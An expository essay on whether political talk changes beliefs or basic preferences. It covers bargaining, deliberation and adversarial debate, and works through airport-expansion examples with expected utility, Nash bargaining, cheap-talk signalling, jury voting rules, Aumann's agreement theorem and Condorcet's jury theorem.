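# How deliberation and adversarial debate change beliefs and preferences

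## Beliefs, preferences and three kinds of talk

Juries, parliaments, company boards and neighbourhood meetings talk before they decide, and people often vote differently after the discussion than they would have before it. Political theorists, economists and psychologists disagree about why. Participants may have learned relevant facts, come to want something else, or struck a deal without changing their opinions.

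The disagreement took much of its present form in democratic theory. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual votes or rankings into one collective decision, usually start from the preferences people already have. Theorists of deliberative democracy, a school that gained ground from the 1980s, answer that a democracy also needs reasoned discussion among equals. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, supported them by arguing that a consumer's choices mainly affect himself, while a citizen's choices also affect other people, who may fairly object if those choices rest on spite or mere conformity. Landwehr, in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, traces the disagreement to how each side understands preferences. Rational choice theorists, who explain decisions as the efficient pursuit of given ends, treat preferences as stable and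 formed outside the decision process, whereas deliberative theorists think they can change during it.

### What lies behind a vote

A *belief* is how likely a person thinks a factual claim is to be true. A *basic preference* is her ranking of outcomes when she takes all the relevant facts as known. A *policy preference* is her ranking of the options on offer, and it depends on both her beliefs and her basic preferences. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) gives an example in which he might switch between nuclear power and coal after learning how each affects the environment, while still preferring a clean environment to a polluted one. List calls basic preferences "fundamental" and policy preferences "surface-level". Other writers call policy preferences derived, induced or action preferences.

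A *value* is a general standard, such as fairness or liberty, by which a person ranks outcomes. People also rank outcomes by plain desire. Landwehr compares someone who wants an ice cream simply because she wants one with someone who wants slavery abolished because it is unjust. Both preferences are basic, because neither person wants the thing as a means to something else, but only the second rests on a value. Basic preferences can therefore change through a change of values or a change of taste.

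*Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster 1995) describes how beliefs about which institutions produce which results link framers' overall goals to their preferences for particular clauses. Large parties typically favour majority voting in single-member districts because they want seats and believe that this system will give them more. Václav Havel and his advisers in Civil Forum, the movement that led Czechoslovakia out of communism, wrote the electoral law for the first free parliament. Majority voting would have let Civil Forum sweep the election. Havel's group saw this as a drawback because they wanted every political tendency in parliament, including the Communists, so they adopted proportional representation. Two parties can thus agree on what each electoral system will do and still rank the systems in opposite orders if their goals differ.

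The usual way to put beliefs and basic preferences together is *expected utility*, which List presents in the form that Leonard Savage gave it in 1954. The person considers the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and gives a number, a utility, to the outcome that each option would produce in each state. The expected utility of an option *a* is then

EU(*a*) = sum over all states *s* of: probability of *s* × utility of the outcome of *a* in *s*

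and she chooses the option for which this sum is highest. The probabilities are her beliefs. The utilities represent her basic preferences. Her policy preference is the ranking of options that comes out.

Take a resident who must vote on the expansion of her local airport, the sort of question on which researchers have had citizens of the New Haven area in Connecticut deliberate. Expansion may bring jobs, which she values at 10. It will certainly bring noise, and *w* is the weight she puts on the quiet she would lose. Keeping the airport as it is counts as zero. If the jobs come, expansion is worth 10 − *w* to her, and if they do not, it is worth −*w*. With *p* as the probability of the jobs, the expected utility of expansion is

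*p* × (10 − *w*) + (1 − *p*) × (−*w*) = *p* × 10 − *w*

and she supports the plan if the total is positive.

| | *p* (chance of jobs) | *w* (weight on quiet) | *p* × 10 − *w* | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 0.4 | 5 | −1 | Against |
| After a change of belief | 0.6 | 5 | +1 | For |
| After a change of basic preference | 0.4 | 3 | +1 | For |

The last two rows have the same vote and the same total. An observer can infer only that *p* exceeds *w*/10 from a vote in favour, so anyone who wants to know which change took place has to measure beliefs and preferences separately.

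The classical theory uses Bayes's rule to revise *p* but has no rule for revising *w*. Under Bayes's rule, the person drops the states that new information excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. To move from 0.4 to 0.6, the resident needs evidence that is 2.25 times as likely to turn up if the expansion will bring jobs as if it will not. As List explains, an agent in the classical picture never changes her preferences over fully specified outcomes, and only new information can alter her choice.

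A change of belief can look like a change in *w*. Suppose an engineer convinces the resident that modern aircraft are much quieter than the ones she remembers. She now minds the expansion less because she expects less noise, but her attitude to noise hasn't changed. The example works only if *w* stands for how much she minds the noise once she knows everything relevant about it, including its effects on her sleep and health. Real preferences are seldom so easy to separate from beliefs. Landwehr describes a chain: someone wants a long life, therefore a healthy diet, therefore food rich in vitamins, therefore fresh vegetables. Learning that frozen vegetables contain more vitamins would change only the last preference, while learning that diet has no effect on lifespan would remove the reason for every preference except the wish for a long life. She also notes that a preference in the middle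 can become independent of its origin, as when people go on caring about a healthy diet for its own sake. She therefore rejects a sharp division into two levels and proposes that preferences become gradually more stable as they become more abstract. Her objection is fair as a description of people, but the distinction remains usable because one can still ask whether a new belief about the facts is enough to explain any particular change.

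### Bargaining, deliberation and adversarial debate

People who *bargain* seek agreement through offers, concessions and threats, and each side takes the other's interests as given. A bargainer wants the other party's consent and doesn't need to change her opinion of the plan. Suppose the resident's vote will decide the matter, and *p* = 0.4 and *w* = 5, so that expansion is worth −1 to her. The airport's director can offer to soundproof her house, which is worth 2 to her. Expansion with soundproofing is then worth −1 + 2 = +1, and she votes for it. Or he can threaten to send the existing flights over her street if the plan fails, which would be worth −2 to her. Expansion is still worth −1, so she votes for it to avoid something worse. If she believes he would carry out the threat only with probability *q*, refusal is worth −2*q*, and she gives way only when *q* is above one half.

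This is why writers on bargaining emphasize credibility. In Elster's later work, as *Explicating Social Action* (Eriksen, 2009) describes it, bargaining depends on threats and promises that each party could carry out outside the room, and so on the parties' power and resources. The director's threat gives the resident a new belief about the director, but she thinks no better of the expansion than before. The constitutional debates that Elster examined contain examples of both promises and threats. Delegates traded votes, each giving way on an issue he cared little about in return for support on one he cared about more. At Philadelphia in 1787, Gunning Bedford warned that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally.

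*Deliberation* is discussion in which people give reasons and may revise their views before deciding. List's working definition describes a procedure in which people communicate, usually before a collective decision, in a setting designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion. "Substantive" means that the discussion is about the options and the reasons for and against them. He separates the procedure from how participants behave, since people in a well-designed meeting may still misrepresent their views or refuse to listen. A speaker who does deliberate presents a claim as valid but accepts that others may show it to be wrong, so every speaker is also a listener who may change their mind.

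At a deliberative meeting about the airport, residents and officials might discuss the job forecast and what happened in towns that expanded earlier, which bears on *p*. They might also discuss how much noise some people should put up with so that others can find work, and the resident may come away giving her own quiet less weight. List distinguishes four ways that opinions can change. Participants may learn new information, notice implications or contradictions in what they already think, reflect on which reasons are relevant or publicly defensible, or come to relate to the other people in the room. Deliberation can therefore change *p* or *w*, but it isn't guaranteed to change either.

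In an *adversarial debate*, such as a trial, someone has assigned or paid each side to win over a listener, whatever that side believes. The speakers are trying to persuade the listener, who will decide, rather than each other. In the airport example, one advocate would argue for the expansion and another against it, with the resident as the jury. Starting from −1, the advocate in favour needs to bring *p* above 0.5 while *w* stays at 5, bring *w* below 4 while *p* stays at 0.4, or combine smaller changes in both. His assignment is only to win her over, so he will stress the hopeful forecast or talk about unemployed neighbours, depending on which seems more likely to sway her. His opponent works against him on both. In economics, *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, similarly distinguishes information-based models of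 the response to persuasive messages from preference-based ones.

These kinds of talk differ in the speakers' aims, which an observer cannot see directly. Eriksen concedes that nobody has found reliable indicators for telling argument from bargaining in practice, and holds that bargaining is as hard to identify as argument. This is partly because self-interested speakers appeal to the common good. For example, large parties that want majority voting talk about stable government, and small parties that want proportional voting talk about broad representation. Elster adds that not all such talk is disguised self-interest, because an appeal to the public interest would gain a speaker nothing if nobody were ever moved by it.

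The setting also affects which kind of talk people use. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret, and Madison later explained that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to keep their positions. Secrecy made it easier for delegates to change their minds, but in Elster's account it also made hard bargaining easier, since nobody had to present a proposal as good for the country. He found both good discussion and hard bargaining in the Philadelphia records, but neither in the records of the French assembly of 1789, which debated in public.

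### What an agreement amounts to

Suppose the resident votes for the expansion after the meeting. If she did so because the director promised soundproofing, her agreement is a compromise, and she has no reason to stand by it if he breaks his promise. If she did so because *p* rose to 0.6, her agreement rests on shared information, and she will oppose the plan again if a better study brings *p* back to 0.4. If instead *w* fell to 3, she has changed her aim. She would keep supporting the expansion until *p* dropped below 0.3, and she would probably also object less to a proposed motorway, even though the airport's job forecast has no bearing on it.

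The difference also limits which disagreements information can settle. Two residents who both have a *w* of 5 and disagree only about the forecast will agree once they have the same evidence and interpret it the same way. But if one has a *w* of 3 and the other a *w* of 8, and both accept that *p* is 0.6, the first arrives at +3 and the second at −2. They agree on the facts but vote on opposite sides, and further study of the job market will bring their votes together only if it moves *p* above 0.8 or below 0.3.

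A changed aim also makes the result harder to judge. The expansion leaves the resident worse off (−1) by her old weight on quiet, but better off (+1) by her new one. Landwehr, following the economist Amartya Sen, points out that preferences both guide action and serve as a measure of welfare, so if talk could change all of them, there would be no independent standard for assessing the talk. She also worries about manipulation. People can often find out whether a measure did what its advocates promised, but the more abstract the preference a speaker has changed in them, the less likely they are to discover that he misled them. The resident can count the jobs in five years, but she has no comparable way to check whether she was right to care less about quiet.

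Much of the theory of political talk falls under three views. In the first, talk is bargaining, and people with fixed interests reach a compromise. In the second, people change their policy preferences because of what they learn from discussion, but their ends stay the same. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe this view as the standard one in rational choice theory. In the third, discussion can change basic preferences, for instance when a person comes to care about a feature of the options that had not affected her ranking before.

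## The view that political talk is bargaining between fixed interests

On the bargaining view, each party comes to a meeting knowing what it wants and leaves wanting the same thing. Elster finds this view in social choice theory, where the aim of politics is the best compromise between opposed private interests that are given in advance. Talk can still matter, because parties use it to make offers and threats and to share or hide what they know.

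### Why take interests as given

Many political conflicts are about dividing something. Two districts may agree on every fact about a school budget and still each want the larger share. Neither has made a mistake that discussion could correct, so they need a settlement.

Another argument for assuming fixed preferences is that it makes explanations easier to test. Researchers can observe what people say and how they vote, but not their preferences. If they may assume a new preference whenever someone votes differently, they can explain any vote after the fact without being able to predict it. If they hold preferences fixed, they have to look for a change in the offers, threats or information, which others can check. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made this case for economics as a whole in 1977.

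A third argument is that bargaining is fairer to the participants. A meeting that sets out to change what people want gives an advantage to those who speak well in public. A resident who bargains over the airport can hold out for soundproofing without having to defend her love of quiet to anyone.

These arguments don't require people to be selfish. A conservation group that trades away a car park to save a wetland has fixed aims too, and it bargains for them as a company would.

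### How threats move a settlement

Suppose two parties in a coalition have 100 million to divide between their programmes. If the talks fail, a caretaker budget will give the first party's programmes 20 million and the second party's 10 million. These sums are the parties' *fallbacks*. Each party values every million equally, and both know all the figures.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other settlement should make one side better off without hurting the other. Parties in identical positions should get the same. The scale on which anyone measures a party's utility should make no difference. Finally, striking out possibilities that the parties would have rejected anyway should not change what they choose. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions: choose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains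 over their fallbacks. If the first party gets *x*, it gains *x* − 20, and the second gains 100 − *x* − 10. The product is

(*x* − 20) × (90 − *x*)

which is 1,200 at *x* = 50, 1,225 at *x* = 55 and 1,200 again at *x* = 60. The maximum is at 55, where each side gains 35. The first party therefore gets 55 million and the second 45 million.

With fallbacks *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first party's share is 50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so only the difference between the fallbacks matters.

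| What changes | Fallbacks | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 and 10 | 55 and 45 |
| The first party finds a better alternative | 40 and 10 | 65 and 35 |
| The first party can block the second's caretaker funds | 20 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| The same threat, at a cost of 5 to the first party | 15 and 0 | 57.5 and 42.5 |

A threat can increase a party's share even if carrying it out would hurt that party, as the last row shows. Giving reasons does not change the shares. If the second party points out that its schools are in worse repair and the first agrees, the division stays at 55 and 45 because the state of the schools changes neither party's fallback. The first party's utilities would change if it came to care about those schools, but Nash's model does not cover such a change because it takes utilities as given.

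In the model, talk can change almost nothing because both sides already know everything. Real negotiators often know only their own fallbacks. If the first party's fallback was 20 million but it convinced the second party that it was 40 million, the first would get 65 million. The second party knows this too, so it has good reason to doubt what the first says about its fallback.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

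Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they can't be verified and don't directly affect payoffs, and the parties' interests may differ. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information an informed speaker can convey through such messages to a listener who has to act.

Suppose the airport's director knows *m*, the size of expansion that local demand would justify, on a scale from 0 to 1. The town council will decide the actual size, *y*, but knows only that every value of *m* is equally likely. The council wants *y* to match *m*, so its payoff is −(*y* − *m*)². The director always wants a somewhat larger expansion than demand justifies, so his payoff is −(*y* − *m* − *b*)², where his bias, *b*, is the extra size he wants.

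He can't credibly report the exact figure. If the council believed every number he gave, he would add *b* to the true one, and the council, expecting this, would stop believing his numbers. A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose he says only whether *m* is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *a*. The council's best choice is then the middle of the range he reports, which is *a*/2 for "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "high".

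The director will report honestly on both sides of the line only if he is indifferent between the two reports exactly at the line. There *m* equals *a*, and his favourite size is *a* + *b*. He is indifferent if this lies halfway between the council's two responses:

*a* + *b* = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = *a*/2 + ¼

and therefore *a* = ½ − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. The council approves 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If *m* is 0.25, the director would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so he truthfully says "low". If *m* is 0.35, he would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "high".

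A report with more than two ranges would not work at this bias. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths *a*, *a* + 0.4 and *a* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small *a* is. As *b* grows, the line between "low" and "high" moves down, and it reaches zero at *b* = 0.25. At that bias or above, the director would always say "high", and the council would learn nothing from him.

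Even the crude report helps both the council and the director. Without it, the council would approve 0.5, and its average squared error would be about 0.083. With it, the error falls to about 0.031, and the director's average loss falls from about 0.093 to 0.041. His loss would fall further, to 0.01, if he could commit himself to giving the exact figure, so his reputation for wanting a large airport hurts him even when he is telling the truth.

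Persuasion is therefore possible even when interests are fixed. The council's policy preference moves from 0.5 to 0.15 or 0.65 because its beliefs change, while its basic preference, for an airport that matches demand, stays the same. How far its beliefs can move depends on how closely the speaker's interests align with its own.

Myers (2012), in *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation*, argues that citizens' ability to share information at all depends on whether their interest in the outcome is that of the majority or the minority. At a public meeting, for example, the few households under a flight path know the most about the noise but also have the most to gain from exaggerating it, so their neighbours may discount even an accurate report.

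### Voting rules and honesty

When people share information and then vote, the voting rule affects whether they have reason to be honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, concluded that a unanimity rule gives them less reason to be honest than other rules do. Many people expect the reverse, because a group that needs everyone's consent has to hear everyone out. The High Court of Australia used this argument in 1993 to defend unanimous jury verdicts.

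In their example, a jury of three tries a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability *p*. All three want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but they differ in how much evidence they require. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt. A less cautious juror, who worries less about a wrongful conviction, wants to convict if at least one does. Before the vote, the jurors hold a straw poll in which each reports what she saw.

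A juror with the lenient standard who saw evidence of innocence has a reason to lie if the others report honestly. Under unanimity, her report can change the verdict only if both others saw evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. An honest report would then lead to acquittal, but with two pieces of evidence against the defendant, she wants a conviction, so she does better by falsely reporting evidence of guilt. The lie carries no risk for her, because if the others also saw evidence of innocence, she can block a conviction by voting to acquit.

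Majority rule removes this protection. Suppose the other two jurors share her lenient standard and also saw evidence of innocence. If she lies, they will think one piece of evidence points to guilt and convict, and she can't stop them. So she must weigh the chance of fooling two cautious jurors into a conviction she wants against the chance of fooling two like-minded jurors into one she doesn't want.

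If each juror is cautious with probability *q*, the first chance is *q*² × *p*(1 − *p*) and the second is (1 − *q*)² × [*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³]. When *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8, they are 0.04 and 0.13, so honesty is the better choice. When *q* is 0.7, they are about 0.078 and 0.047, so she lies. If *p* then rises to 0.9, they become about 0.044 and 0.066, and honesty is again the better choice. Better evidence makes the lie riskier because the others are more likely to have seen what she saw.

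The example works only because the jurors are unsure of each other's standards. Peter Coughlan had shown in 2000 that if jurors know they have different standards, they will not all be fully honest under any voting rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved a general theorem that, under unanimity, full disclosure is possible only if everyone knows that all the members would always agree once they had the same facts. They also concluded that requiring people in public debate to declare their biases before they speak can make them less honest about the facts.

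The theorem concerns full disclosure, so jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict might still share a good deal of information. It also assumes that nobody can check what jurors report. If jurors could show their evidence, unanimity could encourage more disclosure than majority rule. Under unanimity, jurors who lean towards acquittal already have a veto, so only those who lean towards conviction have a reason to hide evidence. The others can treat silence as a sign that the defendant is innocent. Under majority rule, either kind of juror might have a reason to hide evidence, so silence is harder to interpret.

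### What people do in the laboratory

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested whether people withhold information as such models predict. They varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests, whether they could communicate before voting, and whether the group decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity.

Without communication, results differed significantly across the three voting rules, in the direction the theory predicts. With communication, the differences shrank significantly, and decisions became more efficient under every rule. People sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed their private information, and these messages predicted the group's choice well.

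The silent groups' behaviour suggests that people in this setting responded to the voting rule's incentives, so confusion about those incentives is a poor explanation for the honesty of the groups that talked. Something else, perhaps a reluctance to lie, seems to have kept people truthful where the models allow or reward deception.

The result is evidence against models that predict people will widely withhold information, more than against game theory in general. Dino Gerardi and Yariv had already shown, in work that Austen-Smith and Feddersen discuss, that when people can communicate freely before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of possible outcomes. The experiment also doesn't challenge the assumption of fixed interests, because the experimenters set participants' interests through payments. Conversation could change what participants believed about the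 right choice but had little chance to change what they wanted from it.

### Reasons as a bargaining tool

People in politics give reasons for their positions and seldom say what they stand to gain. A defender of the bargaining view has to explain why. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, distinguishes arguing from bargaining by what makes a statement effective. Listeners can assess an argument regardless of who makes it, while the force of a promise or threat depends on the speaker's power to carry it out.

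A speaker with fixed interests may still choose to argue, because open selfishness invites disapproval and a principled stand can look harder to shift than a demand. An opponent may also give way more easily to a reason than to a threat, because it is less humiliating. In all these cases, the speaker argues to get what he already wanted.

A speaker can also turn a threat into an argument by presenting it as a warning. A threat is about what the speaker will do, whereas a warning is a factual claim about what will happen whether he likes it or not. Gunning Bedford drew a rebuke at Philadelphia when he threatened that the small states would find a foreign ally. According to Madison's notes, Bedford explained five days later that he had meant not that the small states would seek foreign help, but that foreign nations with claims on the country would find it in their own interest to take the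 small states by the hand. The danger was much the same, but he now attributed it to the foreign nations.

Elster holds that this kind of pretence restrains the person who practises it, an effect he calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Suppose a resident wants compensation for the twelve houses on her street. She can hardly propose that in public, so she proposes compensation for every house above a certain noise level. If only her twelve houses qualify, nobody will believe that she cares about the principle, so she has to accept a level at which, say, forty do. Once she has defended the principle, she will also find it awkward to drop it when a new motorway brings the same noise to another part of town and her taxes have to pay for the compensation. Her interests have not changed, but she ends up supporting a more general and more expensive scheme than she wanted.

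Having to appeal to principle constrains speakers less when they have more respectable principles to choose from. In an earlier book, Elster put the number of plausible-sounding norms in wage bargaining at well over a hundred, and thought that only an unlucky or inept group would fail to find one to support its claim. A speaker may therefore give up very little. The constraint also needs an audience that punishes selfish or inconsistent arguments, and at least some of its members must care about fairness for its own sake. The bargaining view can explain speakers who disguise their self-interest more easily than it can explain these listeners.

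### Self-interest inside deliberation

Many deliberative theorists took the opposite view and tried to keep self-interest out of deliberation altogether. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) instead allow participants to say what they want for themselves, provided that fairness limits how far they press it and that they aim for a discussion free of coercion. They accept that no real meeting will reach that ideal.

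One reason to allow talk of self-interest is that people can't identify a conflict of interests if nobody may mention their own. A resident who may speak only of the good of the town can't easily tell the meeting that she will lose sleep. Mansbridge and colleagues argue that deliberation should clarify conflicts as well as help people find common ground. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge adds that some conflicts of interest are legitimate and that treating them as part of a larger common good would distort them. Once discussion has made such a conflict clear, the participants may still have to settle it by a vote, which Mansbridge and colleagues regard as a complement to deliberation.

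They also count some negotiation as deliberation. In *integrative* negotiation, the parties look for an arrangement that gives each what it cares about most. Suppose extra daytime flights are worth 7 to the airport and extra night flights are worth 3, while the residents would lose 2 from the daytime flights and 8 from the night flights. If the two sides split the difference and allow half of each, the airport gains 5 and the residents lose 5. If they tell each other what matters to them, they can allow all the daytime flights and none at night, so that the airport gains 7 and the residents lose only 2. Each side has learned something about the other, but nobody has made a threat or changed their basic preferences.

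This blurs the line between the subject matter of deliberation and that of bargaining, because people may now deliberate about their own interests. Giving information is still distinct from using pressure. The article's other admissible type, "fully cooperative" negotiation, also relies on information rather than pressure, since it depends on parties being open with each other. Dividing a fixed sum by threats, as in Nash's example, is still not admissible.

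An integrative deal depends on honest reports about what each side wants, and Crawford and Sobel's model explains why such reports may be hard to believe. The residents could exaggerate the nuisance of daytime flights to get soundproofing as well. The theorem on unanimity raises a related problem. Under majority rule, people's uncertainty about each other's biases can give them a reason to be honest, and that uncertainty disappears when everyone openly declares an interest. Mansbridge and colleagues' case for openness is therefore strongest when participants can check each other's claims or are somewhat reluctant to lie, as Goeree and Yariv's participants seem to have been.

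The other difficulty is that both sides still have fallbacks in a friendly discussion. The residents may be able to block the expansion in court, and both sides know it. Nash's formula suggests a test of how much this matters. The test is whether the agreement would change if the residents' chance of winning in court rose from 10 to 90 per cent while everyone's information about the flights stayed the same. If the same package would satisfy both sides either way, the reasons they exchanged can account for it. If the package would shift towards the residents as their chance improved, the two sides were bargaining, even if neither mentioned the court.

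## The view that discussion changes beliefs and leaves ends alone

If an agreement would have been the same regardless of how much power each side had, the reasons people exchanged must explain it. On the second view of political talk, reasons work by changing beliefs. People who change their minds about a policy have usually changed their beliefs about its effects but still want the same things. Most political argument is therefore about means, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, whether prison deters burglars, or whether a longer runway attracts employers to a town.

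### Arguing about means

Przeworski (1998), in *Deliberation and Ideological Domination*, defines deliberation as discussion intended to change the preferences on which people decide how to act. The definition covers both ends and policy preferences, and new beliefs can change policy preferences. Przeworski asks whether citizens who talk before they vote are more likely to rely on true beliefs about how policies produce outcomes. Stokes (1998), in *Pathologies of Deliberation*, accepts his definition and adds that what people think best for themselves and others often depends on the causal models in their heads.

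Suppose two city councillors both want cheaper housing. One supports rent control because she thinks it holds rents down, and the other opposes it because he thinks it discourages building. If he convinces her that rent control would halve the number of new flats, she may change sides without caring any less about tenants.

Stokes also gives a reason to expect beliefs to move more easily than ends. She writes that persuading a firm believer in laissez-faire that public spending on schools is right may be as hard as persuading someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to prefer strawberry. A speaker who wants votes will therefore do better to talk about a policy's effects. Stokes says only that argument about causes is no less important than argument about norms, which is a weaker claim than that most political argument is about means. Nearly everyone in politics professes broad ends such as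 prosperity, safety and health, which supports the stronger claim. But people who share the same ends may weigh them differently, as the airport's neighbours do with jobs and quiet.

Discussion doesn't always improve the beliefs it changes. Neblo (2005), in *Thinking through Democracy*, quotes Przeworski's complaint that no account of deliberation he knew of allowed for a person with a true "technical" belief (a belief about how things work) to acquire a false one through communication. Unequal knowledge may be a harmless division of labour when people's interests coincide, but when their interests conflict, listeners have to consider what each speaker stands to gain. Neblo finds the complaint surprising because Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher behind much of deliberative theory, wrote at length about distorted communication. But Neblo agrees with Przeworski that deliberative theorists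 must show that people in a free and equal discussion will vote on the basis of good reasons.

Even a listener who reasons perfectly can end up further from the truth in a particular case. In models of *Bayesian persuasion*, a speaker exploits this by choosing what evidence to produce. Stokes suspects that causal beliefs may be easier to manipulate than norms. Landwehr worries more about ends, where people are less likely to discover that a speaker misled them. Both may be right, since a false forecast could be easier both to spread and to expose.

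### Why hold tastes constant?

None of this rules out a change of ends, but Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave economists a reason to avoid assuming one. They preferred to read their title as meaning that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people, so that arguing over them would be like arguing over the Rocky Mountains. The usual reading is that arguing about tastes is pointless because persuasion can't change them. Stigler and Becker wanted economists to explain new behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, including hidden ones.

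One of their examples is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the listener wants musical appreciation, which he produces from his time and skill. Suppose a beginner needs an hour to produce one unit of appreciation, and practice cuts that to half an hour. He may then go from two units a week to five, which raises his listening time from two hours to two and a half, though his tastes haven't changed.

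They explain heroin by the same logic in reverse, because past use makes euphoria harder to produce. If a dose that once gave ten units of euphoria now gives five, and the user insists on at least eight, he increases his intake from one dose to 1.6. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, again with no change in tastes.

A conversation about an airport seldom changes anyone's income, so after a discussion we should look for new information. *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech* points out that cheap-talk models such as Crawford and Sobel's hold preferences over outcomes fixed, so discussion in them can change only beliefs.

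The objection is that this makes stable tastes an assumption of the research, when they should be one of its possible findings. Suppose a resident switches her vote after a meeting, and a survey shows that her estimate of the chance of jobs was 0.4 both before and after. A defender of stable tastes can say that she learned something about the noise instead. If the survey rules that out, the defender can suggest that she learned what her neighbours would think of her, or got better at living with aircraft. Researchers can test each of these explanations, but there will always be another that they haven't tested. In the music example, too, the explanation is the listener's skill, which nobody observes directly, rather than a change of taste.

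Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask economists to judge it by how useful its results are. That is a reasonable defence of a research strategy, but weaker evidence about a particular discussion. A theory may predict how smokers respond to a cigarette tax without showing whether the residents at a meeting came to care less about quiet.

Someone who thinks that discussion changes only beliefs does not have to accept both halves of Stigler and Becker's claim. The view requires each person's ends to stay the same during the discussion, but different people may have different ends.

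### Why honest reasoners with one prior must agree

If discussion works by spreading information, a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) bears on how far it could bring people together under ideal conditions. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A *prior* is the probability a person gives an event before receiving any private information, and a *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

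Suppose four airlines, North, South, East and West, have applied to run a new terminal, and each is equally likely to have won. North and West would hire local people, while South and East would not. Ann has learned which pair includes the winner, North and South or East and West. Ben would have heard if West had won. Each knows what sort of information the other has. In fact North has won, and both want to know the probability that the winner will hire locally.

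| | Ann's possible winners | Ann's probability | Ben's possible winners | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | North, South | 1/2 | North, South, East | 1/3 |
| After Ben says "one third" | North, South | 1/2 | North, South, East | 1/3 |
| After Ann says "still one half" | North, South | 1/2 | North, South | 1/2 |

Before they talk, each can work out the other's answer. Ann would say one half whichever pair she was choosing between, so Ben knows her answer. Ann has ruled out West, so she knows that Ben has heard nothing and that his answer is one third. They know each other's answers and still disagree. But Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his answer. As far as he knows, East may have won, and in that case Ann would be choosing between East and West and couldn't tell whether his answer was one third or one.

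When Ben says "one third", he makes it public that West has not won. Ann already knew this, so her number stays the same. If she had narrowed the winner down to East or West, she would now know that East had won, and her number would have dropped to zero. So when she says "still one half", Ben can rule out East. That leaves North and South, so he moves to one half.

The general proof works by averaging. Take the set of possibilities that remain open as far as common knowledge goes. Ann's private information divides the set into groups. If her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it is also the probability for the set as a whole. The same is true of Ben's posterior. They start from one prior and are considering one set, which can have only one probability, so their posteriors must be equal. Before Ben spoke, all four airlines were in the set, and the overall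 probability was one half. His own number was one third in one group and one in the other, which gives

3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2

on average. Because it differed between the groups, it wasn't yet common knowledge, and the two could disagree.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But a summary can leave out information, so people who exchange only their conclusions may agree and still learn less than people who exchange their evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and each has to give the probability that the coins match. Both say one half, and they would learn nothing by repeating that answer, but they could settle the question by describing their coins.

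Real people may not meet the theorem's conditions. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, examines four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. Two of them are that it is common knowledge between the two people that each revises the shared prior in the standard way, and that each revises it only in response to truths. Lederman argues that weakening such assumptions allows people with a common prior to disagree. These conditions are unlikely to hold at a public meeting where residents suspect each other of exaggerating and reasoning badly.

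The theorem also doesn't cover people who start from different priors. Suppose Ann begins with a probability of 0.5 that the expansion will bring jobs and Ben with 0.2. They read the same report, which is four times as likely to appear if the jobs are coming as if they are not. Ann's probability rises to 0.8 and Ben's to 0.5. If they share the same basic preference, with a weight of 6 on quiet, Ann votes for the expansion and Ben votes against it. Two more independent reports of equal strength would bring them to about 0.98 and 0.94, and both would vote in favour. Shared evidence can overcome different priors if there is enough of it and people agree about what it means, but many policies offer only a few comparable cases to learn from.

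The theorem also does not cover basic preferences. If Ann and Ben agree on the probability of jobs but value quiet differently, they may still vote on opposite sides, and neither has made an error that the other could point out.

### What a group gains by pooling information

For people who do share an aim, the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century how much they can gain by combining their judgements. Suppose three councillors all want to approve the expansion if it will bring jobs and reject it if it will not. Each has a probability of 0.6 of judging correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

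0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The group does better than any one of its members. The probability that the majority is right rises to about 0.683 with five councillors and about 0.98 with 101. If each councillor had only a 0.4 chance of being right, a group of three would do worse than any one of them, with a 0.352 chance of being right.

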